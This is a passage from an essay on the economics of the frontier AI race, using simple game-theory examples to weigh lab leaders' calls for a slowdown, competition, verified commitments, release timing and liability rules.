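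Altman and Musk quickly supported the September essay, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it more cautiously, according to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. Their support fits either reading. Their employees' support does too, because many of them own shares. In July, 1,224 people at the leading companies had signed an open letter on the subject, by Mowshowitz's count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A cartel would not normally ask to involve foreign governments, but the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

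How proposed limits treat followers is a more useful sign. The best open-weight model was about three months behind the leaders in December 2026. If the leaders alone slowed down, they would risk losing most of that advantage, and customers would soon have a cheaper alternative. If the limits also bound followers, the leaders could keep their advantage with less effort. Including followers can still be justified, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a follower builds it. But because the leaders would benefit, they should not decide alone whom the limits cover.

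### When less competition lowers the risk

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that split their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, dividing the same total resources among more companies leads them to put more into speed and raises the risk of catastrophe.

A much simpler example shows why. Suppose that a company gains 10 if it builds AGI first and safely, and that every company loses 10 if the winner causes a catastrophe. All the companies are the same size. A company's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total spending on speed. If it wins, the chance of catastrophe equals the fraction of its own resources that it spent on speed. With *n* companies, each does best by spending a fraction *x* on speed such that

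(1 − *x*) / *x* = 2*n* / (*n* − 1).

| Companies | Fraction spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Each company's expected result | Result for one that drops out while the others carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 29% | −1.4 | −2.9 |

With five companies, each would prefer that nobody built AGI but still races, because a catastrophe would hurt it whether or not it took part. The full model has a similar critical number of companies, above which they race to build AGI even though they expect it to leave them worse off. An executive in that position could warn sincerely about AI, spend billions on building it, and ask for rules that bind everyone. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the University of Chicago's account of the research, draws the same conclusion about the leaders' calls for regulation.

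The example is also relevant to Anthropic's reason for weakening its promise. Suppose one of two companies credibly commits to spending only 10 percent on speed. The other then has less need to hurry, and its best response is to cut its own figure from 20 percent to about 15.5. The chance of catastrophe falls from 20 percent to 13. The first company's expected result rises from 2 to 2.2, and its rival's rises to 3.8. Slowing down alone can therefore help even if the rival promises nothing, as long as the rival also fears a catastrophe and can see that the commitment is real. Kaplan's argument is strongest when competitors see no danger.

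If both companies agreed on 10 percent, each would expect 3.5 and the risk would fall to 10 percent. But either could gain by secretly returning to 15.5 percent, so the agreement would need inspectors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. The risk of secret cheating is the best argument for Amodei's embedded evaluators and for giving them powers that no company can revoke.

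Reducing competition is not always enough, and limiting companies' resources can increase the risk. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. With many companies, it also makes AGI more dangerous, but with few, it makes AGI safer because they spend enough of the extra resources on safety. Limiting computing power could therefore reduce the risk when many companies are racing but increase it when only two or three are. My simple example also leaves out what customers lose when AI arrives later or costs more.

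In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) ask when two companies will release a technology that may be unsafe. Each can release it now, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it privately and wait. Suppose safe and unsafe are equally likely, both companies' products are alike, and testing always gives the right answer. An early release earns 5 if the product is safe and loses 6 if it is not, an average loss of 0.5. Later, a safe product earns each company 5 if both released at the same time. If one released early, the first earns 8 and the second earns 2.

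| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| Company releases early | −0.5 + 0.5 × 8 = 3.5 | −0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 2 |

Each company earns more by releasing early, whatever the other does, so both release early and earn 2. If they agreed to wait, each would earn 2.5 and the public would be safer.

When private testing is unreliable, each company may instead hold back in the hope that the other will take the risk of releasing first, because a release teaches both companies something that testing would not. Companies that coordinated to maximise their joint profit would then release sooner than competitors, and could expose the public to more danger. If the technology is dangerous enough, neither company releases it early, whether or not they coordinate. Choi and colleagues find that a race to release is most likely when being first is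 very valuable and the companies' technologies are similar. Both conditions seem to hold for frontier models.

Even a joint decision would be right for society only under suitable liability rules. If a developer pays for a tenth of the harm it causes, others bear nine times as much as it does, so its incentives are correct only if customers gain nine times its profit. Otherwise, an agreement could help the companies take profitable risks at other people's expense.

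Reducing the reward for being first can also slow the race, without an agreement between competitors. In the example, both companies would choose to wait if the first earned 5.5 and the second 4.5. Rules that let customers move their data and settings to another developer would reduce the reward. They would not affect the advantage a company gets from using its best model to build the next one, but a waiting period required by law would.
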